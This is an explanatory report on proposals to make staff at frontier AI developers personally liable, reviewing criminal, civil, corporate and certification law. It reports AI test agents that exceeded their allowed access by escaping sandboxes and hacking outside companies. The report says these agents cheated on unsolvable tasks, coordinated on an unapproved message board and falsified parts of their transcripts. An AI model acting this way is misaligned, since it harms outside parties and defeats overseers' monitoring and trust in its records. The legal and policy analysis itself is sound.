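# Proposals for personal legal liability of staff at frontier AI developers

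## What personal liability means inside a company

Personal liability is a legal penalty or debt that falls on an individual rather than on the company that employs them. Some legislators, scholars and campaigners want more of it for the staff of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The question is whether a person who makes a decision inside such a company that endangers the public should have to pay, lose the right to work in the field, or go to prison. At present, if anyone is held liable, it is usually the company.

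An incident in July 2026 gave the question some urgency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on July 16 that a swarm of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own) had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own. They were copies of models under test that had escaped a supposedly isolated testing environment, and no human had told them to carry out the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

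Tsetis (2026), who co-founded a supplements company and invests in Anthropic and xAI, argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that corporate penalties are often a small fraction of a company's turnover and valuation, while its leaders can make billions from a risky decision and lose nothing personally if it goes wrong. He points out that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be held personally liable, while one whose decision contributes to a large cyberattack faces no such risk. He leaves open the important question of whether the new liability should be civil or criminal.

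### Who brings the case

In a civil case the injured person or business sues, usually for money. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, writes that a negligence claim normally requires that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury. The claimant has to show this only on the balance of probabilities, and the defendant's state of mind hardly matters. Claimants can sue an employee, but they sue the company because it has the money. Recent bills in Congress also focus on companies. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product-liability claim for harm from AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

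In a regulatory case, a public agency enforces a particular statute. The agency can seek a fine or an order to change practices, and under some statutes it can have a person removed from a post or an industry. It must prove what the statute requires, which often does not include bad intent. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports some support among lawyers and officials for using the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which could treat hacking by a company's AI agents as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. Losing the right to work is a familiar penalty in medicine and finance, where people need a licence or an approval to practise. AI researchers have no licence to lose, so a legislature that wanted this penalty would first have to create most of the system for imposing it.

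Normally only a public prosecutor can bring a criminal case, and the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that this generally requires proving both a wrongful act (or a failure to act where the law required one) and a culpable state of mind. Someone who only helped another person commit a crime is even harder to convict, because the prosecutor must show that the helper meant the crime to succeed, not just that they knew about it.

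### What was in the manager's head

The usual American terms for states of mind come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that has no force until a legislature adopts it. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, its drafters wanted legislatures to replace vague old words such as "maliciously" with four defined terms, from most to least blameworthy: purposely, knowingly, recklessly, and negligently.

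An invented case shows how much they differ. A manager at a frontier AI developer approves an overnight test of whether an unreleased model can break into computers. The model's agents are supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a copy of a network sealed off except for one connection for downloading software. Only a weak filter guards that connection. The agents get past the filter and damage a hospital's records.

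If the manager left the filter weak because she wanted the hospital's records damaged, the damage was her conscious object, so she acted purposely (or with intent, which means the same in the Code). This is sabotage, which existing law already covers.

Suppose instead that she wished the hospital no harm, but the last three runs all got out through the same filter and wrecked whatever they reached, and she approved a fourth with nothing changed. She acted knowingly if she was practically certain that the fourth would harm the hospital. Telling the engineers to stop sending reports would not necessarily help her, because under the Code a person knows a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless she actually believes it is false.

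Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. Here an engineer has written to the manager that the filter has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of failing and that a fix would take two days. The manager reads the message and signs anyway because the launch date is close. Most of the argument at trial would be about whether she consciously disregarded the risk, which depends on the message and whether she took it in, and whether the risk was unjustifiable, which depends on what the test was for. The risk would be much easier to justify if the test had to run that night to find out whether a model already in use was dangerous than if it had to run to keep a schedule.

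If nobody warned her and she never asked whether anyone had checked the filter, a prosecutor could allege at most negligence, meaning that she should have been aware of the risk but was not. Under the Code, negligence also requires a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. Civil negligence requires only an ordinary lapse, so she could lose a lawsuit over the same facts without having committed a crime.

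Strict liability requires no bad state of mind. The manager would be liable even if she had brought in specialists, replaced the filter and delayed the test by a month, and the agents had then escaped through a flaw that nobody had ever seen. The Code calls this "absolute liability" and restricts it to minor offences and to other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it.

If a statute creating a new AI offence does not specify a state of mind, the Code's default is to require purpose, knowledge or recklessness, and negligence is not enough. A bill meant to cover managers who never asked about a risk therefore has to mention negligence expressly.

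### Why a company's conviction stops at the company

*Respondeat superior* ("let the master answer") is the rule that a company is liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. The US Supreme Court applied it to crimes in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States*. A railroad had paid illegal rebates to favoured shippers, and prosecutors charged both the company and its assistant traffic manager. As Just Security summarises the ruling, a company is guilty of its employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

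Under this rule, an employee's guilt becomes the company's, but the company's guilt does not pass to its chief executive or the employee's colleagues. To convict any of them, a prosecutor has to prove that person's own act and state of mind. The company cannot go to prison but can pay a large fine, which helps explain why cases end with the company.

In the standard example, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people. The state's theory was that Ford's executives knew of the design flaw and chose to save money, but the defendant was the company, and the jury acquitted it. At Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, the chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty, and three other officers were convicted at trial. The evidence in that case was that staff had deliberately helped advertisers by editing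 their advertisements and coaching them on how to get past the site's own moderation, which is very different from running a weak filter.

AI agents complicate criminal liability. Johnson reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", accounts of the July 2026 intrusion would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". If employees had carried out the intrusion, OpenAI could have been guilty through them. But respondeat superior requires a guilty employee, and here software did the breaking in. Just Security raises the possibility that courts might one day treat an agent's acts as falling within the scope of its "employment". Until they do, a crime that requires intent or knowledge may have no culprit, whether an employee or the company.

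### Who ends up paying

A staff member may pay nothing even after a judgment against them, because the company may indemnify them, meaning it pays their legal costs, settlements or fines. The law of the state where the company is incorporated largely sets the limits on indemnification. Delaware law matters most here, since Anthropic's certificates of incorporation, described in Willison (2026), come from that state.

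Section 145 of Delaware's corporation statute, in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), lets a company cover a director's, officer's or employee's legal fees, settlement, judgment and fine when an outsider sues or a prosecutor brings charges. The person must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, the person must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. A conviction does not by itself create a presumption that someone failed this test. The manager who signed to keep the launch date might well pass, because she was trying to help her employer.

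The statute is stricter about suits brought on the company's behalf, typically by shareholders who accuse its leaders of damaging it. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that the company cannot cover the judgment in these suits. It can pay legal expenses, but it needs the court's approval to do so if the court finds the person liable to the company.

Coverage of legal costs also depends on rank. A director or senior officer who wins the case has a statutory right to recover defence costs. For everyone else, the statute says only that the company "may" pay, so an engineer without a contractual promise depends on the employer's goodwill. The company can also advance legal fees during a case. Directors and officers must first promise to repay the money if they are found not to qualify for reimbursement, while the company can set its own terms for other employees.

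Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance can cover more than indemnification. A Delaware company cannot indemnify someone for conduct in bad faith, but section 145 lets it buy insurance for that person "whether or not" it could have indemnified them itself. The state's Supreme Court read this literally in 2021. Executives of the food company Dole had manipulated its share price before taking it private, and former shareholders sued. Claims Journal (2021) reports that the court unanimously ordered the insurer RSUI to pay $12,321,096 towards the settlement despite the fraud. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Fraud Is Insurable Under D&O Policy* (2021), the judges left it to insurers to exclude fraud from their policies, and to the legislature to forbid such cover if it wished.

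Delaware does set one limit, for captive insurers, which belong to the companies they insure. Their policies must exclude deliberate crimes, deliberate fraud, knowing violations of law and illicit personal profit, but only once a final judgment has established them, and a defendant who settles never reaches a final judgment. (The exclusion also gives way where the company could have indemnified the person anyway.)

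Insurance can cover an employee's fine, but it cannot spare them prison or restore their career after a ban from the industry. A bill that relies on fines alone may therefore do little more than add to the company's costs, unless it also forbids the company and its insurers to pay the fines.

### Who decides what at a frontier developer

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who do, and the company decides how to organize everyone below the board. The board may itself answer to an unusual body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five members and whose voting rights grow, inter.capital reports, until it can appoint a majority of the directors. A board would rarely hear about a single overnight test, and if it did, it would probably be through a staff report. The law fully protects directors who rely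 on such reports in good faith.

The chief executive typically sets launch dates and decides how much money and how many people to assign to safety work. The head of safety oversees model evaluations and advises on releases. That person's power to stop anything varies, because officers have whatever duties the bylaws or the board give them, and "head of safety" has no fixed legal meaning. A research lead, like the manager in the invented case, chooses and approves the experiments. Engineers build the sandbox and read its logs. Outside contractors may test the model or supply the filter without any say over when the test runs.

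In the invented case, the engineer knows the most about the filter but has the least power over the schedule. The chief executive could easily move the launch date but may not even know the filter exists. An offence that depends on knowledge will therefore tend to reach people in positions like the engineer's, while one that depends on authority will tend to reach senior executives.

### Four designs

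The proposals for AI deal with that mismatch in four ways. One requires a senior person to certify to a public authority, in a sworn statement, that the developer has met its safety duties, as early drafts of California's vetoed bill SB 1047 did. A person who signs the statement knowing it is false commits perjury, but one who honestly believes it does not, even if it turns out to be wrong.

Another form of personal liability comes with a particular job. Whoever holds the job is liable for certain failures because they had the power to prevent them, whether or not they knew about them. Tsetis describes working under something close to this in the supplements business, where he was legally responsible if the products caused harm. He says it made him worry about dangers that were not on any checklist.

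A third design makes carelessness itself an offence. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, Baker (2026) argues that existing law would be enough if state prosecutors were willing to use it. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want a new law, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the act would impose criminal and civil liability on developers who lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and who knew or should have known that their agents were capable of it. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so it would also cover a manager who never asked whether the agents could hack.

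The last is an outright ban, which makes building a certain kind of system a crime even if it never hurts anyone. Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes this form and would carry a 20-year prison sentence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*. Under a ban, the quality of the filter would no longer matter. The dispute would be over whether the model was of the forbidden kind and which of the people who worked on it had "built" it.

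## What existing law can do to an individual developer

Legislatures would have little need for these proposals if prosecutors and injured people could already hold individuals liable for a serious AI accident. The July 2026 intrusion is a good test of whether they can. OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its agents did, and a less detailed one of what its staff knew at the time.

### Who knew what before the intrusion

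OpenAI was testing how well its models, including one it never meant to release, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models, running as agents, were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other, though they could fetch software packages from a server OpenAI ran. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and ended up breaking into other companies' systems.

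Warning signs appeared well before July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the package server to exchange messages, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders traced it to the hacking tests and found that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

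A week later the server failed under the load, and on July 5 responders found signs that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared password from new work and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted the tests on July 7. By the next day agents had found another way out through a previously unknown flaw.

Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

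OpenAI says that in early July its incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. It says it had software for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one, which suggests that the old rules were vague on this.

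The only independent account so far, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is about the agents. It describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack, and found that more than 90% of the agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace quickly took part. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, so the public account of which employees knew what still comes from OpenAI. A prosecutor might also have trouble using the logs as evidence, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the three examined, though only on a small scale.

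Nobody in this account closely resembles the manager in the invented case, who read a specific warning and signed anyway. The on-call staff knew that the agents were misusing the server but seem to have thought the run could safely continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders who could have cancelled the whole programme did not know what the on-call staff knew. Someone also decided which tests the monitoring software would cover, perhaps long before these events and for reasons that seemed sensible then. More evidence could change this assessment, especially the messages staff sent each other on June 27 and July 5.

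### The other developers' disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search more than 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm it worked with on the tests. Two of the three organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

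Meta followed in August, blaming a "misconfiguration" for a model that got onto the internet during testing and hacked another company. Google followed in September, having been one of the few large developers with no such lapse to report, as Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May during a test that Irregular was running. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the break-ins to human error in setting up the test.

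On September 25, OpenAI said that its agents had also used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, but that it had found no sign that they had reached anything private. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce separately found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education site.

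Anthropic said it takes full responsibility for its three incidents. That statement may help the victims in a civil case against the company, but it does not identify a person who did wrong. In the Anthropic and Google cases, the mistake also arose between two companies, each of which might reasonably have expected the other to check the connection. To charge an individual, a prosecutor would first have to establish whose job it was to check.

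### The federal hacking law

The obvious criminal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. Its closest offence covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and so obtains information from a "protected computer".

Most of this is easy to prove for the Hugging Face intrusion. A protected computer is, in practice, almost any machine connected to the internet. The agents obtained information, including the four private repositories. They also had no authorisation. The passwords they used were available on the public internet, but finding a password does not give anyone permission to use it.

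The Act is hard to apply when AI agents accessed the computers, because it punishes persons and an agent is not one. That alone would not protect a human who used the agents as a tool, since federal law has long treated anyone who "willfully causes" a criminal act as though they had committed it. An engineer who told the agents to break into Hugging Face would be as guilty as if he had broken in himself. No one at OpenAI is known to have done anything like that.

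So the case fails on intent. Justice Department policy, which Johnson quotes, requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known on July 11 that its agents were inside Hugging Face. The closest thing to a guilty mind in the published record is the written reasoning of one agent, which described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", but no rule of criminal law lets a prosecutor attribute that statement to an engineer who had not read it.

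Ohm substitutes "OpenAI employee" for "AI agent" wherever it appears in the reports. This is persuasive because it supplies the missing element by turning software into a person who knew what he was doing. It seems a fair way to describe how serious the conduct was, but it does not help much with charging any real employee, because the substitution does not change what that employee knew.

The Act does use the word "recklessly" in an offence of damaging a computer, but that offence also requires intentional access without authorisation. Recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. The offence would cover a hacker who broke in on purpose and carelessly wiped a disk, but not the manager who carelessly let her agents out, because she did not intend any access.

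Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. He was also unsure that amending it would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to apply the same way to any technology.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon, disagrees. He thinks only the first company whose agents did this can say it did not know they could. He argues that after several such incidents, another would be "at a minimum knowing".

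Kajunju's argument is better suited to the next intrusion than to the ones already disclosed. Google's incident happened in May, two months before the public learned about the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic found its three only by going back through old transcripts. In neither case could the staff have learned from OpenAI's experience. Even for a future intrusion, knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from being practically certain that a particular run will reach somebody else's computer. Repeated incidents most easily prove awareness of a risk, which is recklessness, and the hacking law doesn't punish reckless access.

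A private suit under the Act would run into the same problem. Victims can sue for losses caused by a violation, but they have to show that one occurred, and the Act expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. In any case, Hugging Face chose not to sue. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) points out that Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the repairs instead, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

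### Whether prosecutors want a case

Federal authorities have shown little interest in a criminal case. The FBI declined to comment in July, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). At a congressional hearing in September, its director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) adds that the FBI had announced no investigation by September 24. Attorney General Todd Blanche seemed slightly more open to a case, saying that the Justice Department would investigate "anyone associated with AI" who broke the criminal law.

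As of early December 2026, there is no public record of criminal charges against anyone over the Hugging Face intrusion or the incidents at the other developers. Charges remain possible because the usual limitation period for federal crimes is five years. Patel's priorities are a choice about resources that a later director could reverse, and they do not bind state prosecutors.

State prosecutors can charge crimes of recklessness, but these mostly cover death and physical injury. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers, with some hesitation, to a tiger's owner who left the cage unlocked. Just Security recounts a similar case from California, in which Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had threatened or attacked people and other animals about 30 times. She ignored repeated advice to muzzle and train them, and they killed a neighbour.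 A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the state's Supreme Court held that for a murder charge of this kind, the defendant must have been aware that their conduct endangered another person's life.

Nobody died in the Hugging Face intrusion, and stolen code repositories do not endanger lives. But if the agents in the invented case had altered a patient's records at the hospital and the patient had died of the wrong treatment, a prosecutor could at least consider a manslaughter charge against the manager who had read the engineer's warning.

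Prosecutors have not usually charged the people who built a machine, even when it killed someone. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged neither it nor its engineers. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show at the time. Her failure was simple and happened just before the crash, whereas any failure by the engineers would have been spread over many design decisions, none of which looked like a crime.

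### Helping someone else commit a crime

When a person uses a chatbot to plan a crime, prosecutors have a human culprit and can ask whether anyone at the developer was an accessory, meaning someone who helped or encouraged the crime without carrying it out.

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into the part that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, may have played in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels" or otherwise procures a crime counts as a principal and can receive the same punishment as the person who committed it, even if they were not present.

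The rule applies to individuals as well as companies, so in principle Uthmeier could charge an OpenAI employee. But an accessory must intend the crime to succeed, and no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. An employee who approved a weak safety filter would in some sense have made the crime easier, but without intending to.

Repeated warnings might not fill that gap. In 2014 federal prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that officials had told it several times what it was carrying. FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. The judge reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove intent, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 2023 civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, holding that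 failing to stop terrorists from using a platform was not the same as aiding them.

Matthew Galeotti, a Justice Department official, told software developers in August 2025 that makers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but he also said that the law was technology neutral, so AI developers could reasonably expect the same treatment.

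On September 8, Uthmeier proposed a new law that would impose criminal penalties on technology companies whose AI products people use to facilitate crimes, as reported in FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). According to Nair's *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (2026), the plan builds on the accessory statute and would cover companies with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. A company could be an accessory if a person who gave the criminal the same advice as its system would have been one.

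This would partly avoid the problem of intent, but for the company's liability rather than its staff's. The penalties Nair lists are fines, restitution to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the business. The last could not apply to an engineer, and the list includes no prison term. Nair also writes that the plan would cover owners and those who profit from a system, and a founder with a large shareholding is arguably both. Uthmeier's office was still working on the proposal with legislators in September, so it is too early to say whether the final text would cover such a person.

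Florida's third action does target an individual. In June 2026 the state brought a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive trade practices. Courts have always been more willing to hold executives liable alongside their companies in civil cases than in criminal ones.

### Suing the executive personally

The basic civil rule is that people are liable for the wrongs they commit themselves, including at work. Under respondeat superior, the injured person can also sue the employer, but the employee remains liable. An executive is likewise liable if she personally took part in the wrong, including by ordering or approving it, but not merely because she runs a company that harmed someone.

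In California, directors can be sued personally for their part in a harm even if they neither inflicted it themselves nor intended it, as *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986) shows. After a burglary, a woman put up extra lights outside her home in a condominium complex. The directors of the owners' association ordered her to remove them. She switched them off, and an intruder attacked her that night. The state's Supreme Court held that she could sue the directors personally for negligence, as well as the association, because by her account they knew of a specific danger, had the power to deal with it and acted unreasonably.

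The manager in the hypothetical case would face a serious risk of liability under this rule because she knew about the filter, had authority over the test and approved it. The hospital would still have to show that she owed it a duty of care, and courts are often reluctant to find one when carelessness has caused only financial loss. A claim over a death or injury avoids that obstacle, which is one reason the first suits against AI executives have come from bereaved families.

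Megan Garcia brought the first prominent suit of this kind in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users converse with invented characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida, she sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders asked to be dropped from the case, arguing that they had too little connection with Florida for its courts to have power over them.

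That defence is often more useful to an individual than to a company. A company that sells a service across the country can expect to face suits in many states, but a founder who has worked only in California can argue that he personally did nothing in Florida. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead and did not release the founders at that stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Shazeer and De Freitas had personally done anything wrong.

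In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. They try to satisfy the participation rule by alleging that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test it. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. If the Raines can prove their account of the launch, they could base Altman's liability on his own decision rather than his title. They would still have to prove that the extra testing would probably have prevented their son's death.

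No published ruling appears to have settled whether Altman is personally liable in that case, and no US court is known to have held an AI founder or chief executive personally liable for harm done by a model. The participation rule is long established, so the lack of judgments probably has more to do with how new the suits are, and with settlements, than with any doubt about the law.

The rule can be hard to use in practice because the evidence that an executive took part in a decision is usually in the company's internal messages, which claimants cannot see until the case is well under way. The Raines had to rely on press reports for the claim about safety testing. Executives are also harder to sue if they put little in writing or leave awkward decisions to subordinates.

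### The duty of oversight

Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have held that company directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious legal and safety problems to their attention, and must not ignore the warnings it produces. In January 2023 the state's Court of Chancery extended this duty to officers, in a suit by shareholders who accused the former head of human resources at McDonald's of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment.

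An officer's duty normally covers only his own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company. A head of safety at a frontier AI developer would have to make sure warnings about dangerous tests reached him, and then deal with them or report them to his superiors. According to the court, an officer may have to speak up about an especially serious warning even when it concerns another department.

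On paper, this kind of shareholder claim fits the events of summer 2026 better than anything in the criminal law. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and that staff who saw the message board in May did not make its significance clear to the people running incident response in July. A shareholder could argue that the company had no working system for reporting misbehaviour by its agents. OpenAI also says that the safety work after the intrusion came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and such a suit would try to recover that kind of loss.

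Winning would be harder, because the shareholder would have to prove bad faith, meaning that the officer knew he was failing in his duty or deliberately ignored a warning. A poor reporting system is not enough if he was honestly trying to run a good one. OpenAI investigated the June alert and rebuilt the server in July, so its responders were plainly responding to the danger, even if they misjudged it badly.

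The claim also belongs to the company. Shareholders can normally bring it only if they first ask the board to sue, or show that the directors could not judge the matter fairly. Any money recovered goes to the company, so Hugging Face, or the hospital in the hypothetical case, would get nothing. The duty binds only directors and officers, which leaves out most engineers and many research leads.

A derivative suit has one advantage over the other civil claims. Delaware forbids the company to indemnify an officer for the judgment, so an officer who lost would have to rely on insurance or pay the money himself.

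### What the new proposals would add

For a purely digital accident like the Hugging Face intrusion, the largest gap is in criminal law. A developer's staff can take a serious risk with other people's computers, be wrong, and commit no crime, because the hacking law requires intent and the laws on recklessness mostly require danger to life. The proposed carelessness offences, including the one in the AI Agent Accountability Act, try to close this gap. They would make the weak safeguard itself a crime, so a prosecutor would no longer need to prove that someone meant to hack anyone. Slabe wants a similar offence that only a company could commit.

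The next problem is that the people who saw the warning signs in May and June could not, or did not, stop the tests, while the people in charge say they did not understand what was happening. Under existing law, this gives both groups a nearly complete defence. If liability attached to a senior post, whoever held the post would lose that defence.

A sworn safety certificate would address the same problem earlier by requiring a senior person to find out what the staff know before signing. At present, there may be no official report to falsify. Slabe cites an analysis, published three days after OpenAI's disclosure, in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require the company to report the intrusion.

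Finally, nearly all the law described here applies only after someone has suffered harm. A manslaughter charge requires a death, and a civil claim requires an injury or a loss. A ban on superintelligence could be enforced before any harm occurred. Its supporters think this matters because the first serious accident with such a system could kill everyone, making later prosecution impossible.

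## Sworn safety certification and California's SB 1047

In May 2024 the California Senate passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. It would have made a senior executive at each frontier AI developer swear, on pain of prison, that the company was meeting its safety duties. The vote was 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Legislators removed the oath in August and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so nobody ever signed such a certificate. But Wiener and his colleagues rewrote the clause several times in public, and the successive versions make it fairly clear who could have been liable under it.

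### What the officer had to swear

The clause reached its final form on July 3, 2024, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost above $100 million, and to large modifications of them. Each year that such a model was in commercial or public use, its developer had to send a certificate of compliance to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Government Operations Agency. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it under penalty of perjury. The developer also had to file a sworn certificate within 30 days of first releasing a model, though that provision did not say who had to sign it.

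The officer had to swear that the company had complied with a long list of duties. The company had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write and follow a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It also had to put reasonable safeguards in place and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The company had to report safety incidents to the Division within 72 hours, so an officer who knew of an unreported one could not honestly sign.

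Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. An engineer can test whether the shutdown works. Checking whether staff followed the protocol takes longer, but the bill required the protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to tell. Whether the remaining risk is "unreasonable" is a matter of judgement, and well-informed people at the same company might disagree.

The certificate also had to describe the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. The officer had to explain how they had verified compliance, including what they had read, what testing supported the certificate and how to contact any outsiders they had relied on. From 2028 the developer would have had to attach its latest independent audit.

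The yearly duty covered only models in commercial or public use, which left a large gap. OpenAI would not have needed a yearly certificate for the model it tested in July 2026 but never meant to release, however dangerous the tests were.

### How the wording changed

Wiener's first draft put the oath in a different place. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), introduced on February 7, a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the finished model would have a hazardous capability. If it could, it was exempt from most of the bill's other duties but had to explain its reasons in a certificate under penalty of perjury. If it could not, it had to take precautions and file a yearly certificate signed by its chief technology officer. Of these two certificates,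 the draft attached the penalty of perjury only to the one with no named signatory, which may have been an oversight.

The text that the California Legislature printed on April 8 still had the gap. By then the bill also excused a good-faith error about a model's capabilities if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied with the other duties. The April 16 amendments closed the gap, so that both the yearly certificate and the one due after release had to be made under penalty of perjury.

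On June 5 the California Legislature made the oath easier to take by replacing "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance", and added that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Two weeks later the Assembly's privacy committee proposed removing the pre-training exemption, along with the sworn statement about an untrained model and the good-faith clause.

This deletion weakened the main complaint about the bill. Swearing before training starts that a model will be unable to do certain things is close to swearing to a forecast. Under the bill's text from late June, the officer would have sworn mostly to what the company had done, along with some judgements about risk.

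### What perjury requires

Under section 118 of California's Penal Code, a person commits perjury if they wilfully certify, under penalty of perjury, that a material statement is true when they know it is false. Section 126 sets the punishment at two, three or four years in custody. A prosecutor cannot rely solely on one witness who contradicts the defendant to prove that the statement was false.

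Suppose a chief technology officer reads and replies to a report in March that the company's shutdown drill failed and that copies of the model kept running on rented machines. In April she certifies that the company can shut the model down. This is perjury, and the report and her reply would be most of the evidence. The company would struggle to indemnify her, because she could hardly claim to have acted in good faith.

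Another officer might certify, after months of testing and an outside review, that his company's model poses no unreasonable risk to the power grid. If criminals later used the model to black out a city, his certificate would have been wrong, but he would not have committed perjury if he really believed it. This would be true even if he had been careless in forming that belief. The company could still face a civil case for failing in its duties.

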